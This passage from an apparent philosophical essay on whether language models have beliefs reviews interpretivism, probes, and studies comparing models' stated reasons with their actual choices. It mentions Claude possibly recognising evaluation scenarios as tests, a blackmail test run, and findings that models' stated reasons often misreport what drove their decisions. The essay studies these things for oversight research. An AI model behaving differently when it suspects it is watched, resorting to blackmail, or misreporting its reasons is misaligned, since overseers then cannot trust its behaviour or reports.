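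The second premise might be true of language models, but this hasn't yet been shown. The abstract doesn't describe a model with two equally good interpretations. The doctor's bets aren't an example either, because other evidence about her supported one interpretation over the other.

### Ways to narrow the options

One reply rejects the first premise, interpretivism, and holds that beliefs are internal states with certain causes and effects. Facts about those causes and effects can then favour one interpretation even when behaviour does not. The doctor's bets depend on the probability she assigns multiplied by the value she puts on winning, so a probability of 1/4 and a value of 1 lead to the same bets as a probability of 1 and a value of 1/4. Someone who could see inside her head might find one state that changes with the patient's symptoms and another that changes with her feelings about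 the bet, and could then examine the two factors separately.

Quine thought that indeterminacy would remain even if we knew every physical fact, because those facts need interpreting too. He has a point, since knowing that a state changes with the symptoms doesn't tell us how strong a belief each of its values stands for. Lewis thought that if two very different solutions for Karl met every constraint we knew of, that would only prove that we hadn't yet found all the constraints, but he seems to be expressing confidence rather than giving an argument.

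The abstract suggests stricter standards of rationality or behaviour as an alternative. For example, interpreters could require an agent's beliefs to obey the laws of probability exactly and to stay the same whatever the wording of a question. But no real agent meets such standards. Smolin and Wilder point out that people contradict themselves in most of the ways that language models do. Standards that are too strict will rule out every interpretation, but several may fit again if researchers relax them enough to allow for mistakes.

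Researchers can also accept some indeterminacy. Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. A reading of 20 in Celsius and one of 68 in Fahrenheit give the same temperature, and both scales capture the same facts, such as which of two rooms is warmer. Similarly, whatever all the acceptable interpretations have in common is a fact about the agent. Suppose that on some of them an activation in Claude is the judgment that the scenario is a test, and on others the judgment that it is a story. If they all imply that Claude took the engineer to be unreal, researchers can conclude that it did without choosing between them. This would often be enough for their purposes, such as deciding how much weight to give Claude's good behaviour.

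Goldstein and Levinstein mention the more drastic possibility that models differ so much from people that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts of mind apply to them. In that case, it might be more useful to ask what new concepts we should devise.

### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede's doubt about separating belief from acceptance is part of a wider argument that researchers must observe behaviour in varied settings, as well as examine internal states, to distinguish between rival attitudes. Since belief responds to evidence and acceptance to what is at stake, researchers could change the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then change the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed. With a language model, they could also vary its training or instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use, and the earlier conversation.

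Friedman and Duede cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues as an example of this approach. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, the researchers repeated both steps. Without needing to look inside the models, they found that the models' stated views had changed significantly and that their choices had changed in line with those views.

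They also draw on the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who argued in 2017 that neuroscience had come to neglect behaviour. Some fish locate objects by producing an electric field, and researchers had studied how the brains of these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. When researchers watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey affects only a small area of the body. They then tried signals that covered only a small area and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

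This is a good argument against relying on a probe trained and tested on one narrow set of statements, but not against internal evidence in general, because researchers can also read and change activations while varying the stakes, the evidence and the instructions. Friedman and Duede accept that such work is worth doing, but they don't think it will provide most of the explanation.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*. They think systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense, and they reject starting from low-level details of the computation. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever hold that the findings of mechanistic interpretability are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states. They imagine that the brain contains a module that constrains what the brain does without being directly part of its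 neural circuits. Scientists who recorded only neurons firing would never discover the module, although they would need it to explain how the brain works.

They are probably right that internal findings aren't necessary, since people successfully ascribed beliefs to one another long before anyone knew about neurons. A probe's reading isn't sufficient either, because it may track something other than what the model believes. But internal findings can still be evidence, just as fingerprints are evidence of guilt without being necessary or sufficient for it. The imaginary module also has no clear equivalent in a neural network, where developers can read all the weights and activations. Developers might fail to recognise a pattern spread over millions of those numbers, but better methods of analysis could correct that.

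### The case for looking inside

Goldstein and Levinstein think it may be easier to show that models have beliefs by examining their representations than by interpreting what they do. They argue that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to the models. However, they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those dispositions, which comes mostly from games, suggestive but inconclusive.

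Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, gives a different reason for looking inside a model. He is responding to Microsoft researchers who gave GPT-4 tests modelled on those that psychologists use, and concluded that it showed signs of general intelligence. Grzankowski says that when a child passes such a test, we infer intelligence partly because we already know that children's brains work much like adults' brains. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, and it was trained on a vast amount of text from the internet, so it might pass by different means.

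Grzankowski gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was reacting to cues that people gave without meaning to. Because Hans got the right answers without calculating, Grzankowski argues that it matters how a system arrives at its answers.

But the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this by changing the setting, without having to look inside Hans. Hans did badly when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The example therefore supports Friedman and Duede at least as well as it supports Grzankowski.

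Internal evidence is most valuable when researchers can't create the setting they need. They would like to know what Claude does when it is sure that nobody is testing it, but every experiment they run is a test, and Claude might notice. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether it did. A reading of Claude's activations could conflict with what Claude says and does, which would give researchers some evidence that behaviour doesn't, though the reading may be wrong.

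### Stated reasons and actual choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (June 2026) compared the choices that models make with the reasons they give. Each problem described two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to choose the option that would do the most for a goal such as a patient's health over five years, and name the attribute that had mattered most.

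They used 400 problems to find a pattern in the choices and another 100 to test it. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a version that reasons at length and one that doesn't. If P is the probability that a model chooses option A, the pattern is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

where each d is the number of levels by which A is better on one attribute, and each β is the weight that the model seems to give that attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, β₀ is zero, and the drugs are equal in other respects. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose B, and safety is the attribute that best explains the choice.

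The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the formula's attribute only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. The choices implied by these scores agreed with the formula's predictions 76.7% of the time, and the highest-scoring attribute matched the formula's attribute 61.3% of the time.

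Some of the disagreements arose where the two most important attributes had nearly equal effects. The stated attribute differed from the formula's in 42.0% of these cases, compared with 11.0% where one attribute was clearly ahead. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in no more than 0.3% of cases.

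When the formula and the model's stated reasons disagree, the formula might be wrong and the stated reasons correct. To check, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute from the descriptions. Removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the one in the model's stated reasons changed it 36.0% of the time. So the formula was usually the better guide to the model's choices, although the stated reasons had some relevance.

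Freedman and Toni claim only that these results support a weak form of belief, limited to decisions of this kind. Even this claim may be too specific, because a large weight for efficacy could mean that the model believes efficacy helps patients most, or that it prefers effective drugs for their own sake. The instruction to improve the patient's health favours the first reading, but only if we assume the model was trying to follow it.

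The study gives even less information about internal states. The researchers fitted each set of weights to 4,800 responses, so the weights describe how a model tends to choose, not what happened in any one run. Removing an attribute from the prompt shows that the information affected the model's choices, but not which activations carried it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In a September 2026 study, Smolin and Wilder reduced the problem of unknown desires by telling the models what to aim for. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

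The researchers asked sixteen questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. Most of the decisions came with instructions in one of three forms. For example, the researchers might tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, tell it that missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or offer it a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. A model that aimed only for the best expected result would switch from no to yes at 20% in all three.

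If a model has a degree of belief about a case, then one number z between 0 and 1 should account for all its answers. For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder fitted

logit(P(yes)) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(x) means log(x / (1 − x)), and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction is important, because with a flexible enough formula one number could encode any pattern of answers.

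The researchers estimated z from a model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The less capable models were much harder to predict. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference. For the best models, the predictions also remained accurate for kinds of instruction and subject areas they had not used to fit the formula.

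The answer to a single question asking for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers, again for the best models. The models Freedman and Toni studied were much less reliable when reporting their reasons. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but perhaps models can report their probability estimates more accurately than the reasons for their choices. If so, Claude's remark that a scenario looks like a test is better evidence of its suspicion than its explanation of its good behaviour is of its motives.

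The fitted formula is also mildly indeterminate. If we replace logit(z) with c + k · logit(z), for any number c and any positive k, we can adjust α and β so that every yes-or-no prediction stays the same. This is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. We therefore can't determine from the decisions alone whether a model's degree of belief is 0.2 or 0.5. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probability a model states is, on average, equal to z. That is reasonable when the model has no motive to mislead, but less so when it may be trying to pass a test.

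The tests didn't fully control for desires either. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent question in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, but don't decide whether it is irrational. Since the cases were the same, an attitude to betting seems a more likely explanation for the higher z than a different belief.

A high score shows that a model's answers fit together as they would if it had a degree of belief about each case. It doesn't show what inside the model makes them fit together, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief has to correspond to a particular kind of internal state. The sixteen answers also came from sixteen separate runs, so the number z describes what the model is disposed to say and do when it sees a certain case, and can't be a measurement of a single activation in one run.

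Another of their experiments came closer to examining a single run. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five different pieces of reasoning about each of thirty cases. After each piece, they asked the model for a probability five times, starting from the same text each time. About half of the variation in a model's answers to one case depended on which piece of reasoning it had just written. So two runs of the same model on the same case can end up with different beliefs, in this behavioural sense.

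Researchers could combine this method with an intervention on the blackmail run. They could stop the run just before Claude replies, make many copies, and continue each one with a different question or decision. Some questions would have to be indirect, because asking Claude whether it is in a test might make it suspect one. The researchers could then change a single activation from before the copies diverge and repeat all the questions. If the answers changed together, as they would if Claude had become less sure that it was in a test, that would be evidence that the activation realised the belief the researchers had inferred from its behaviour.
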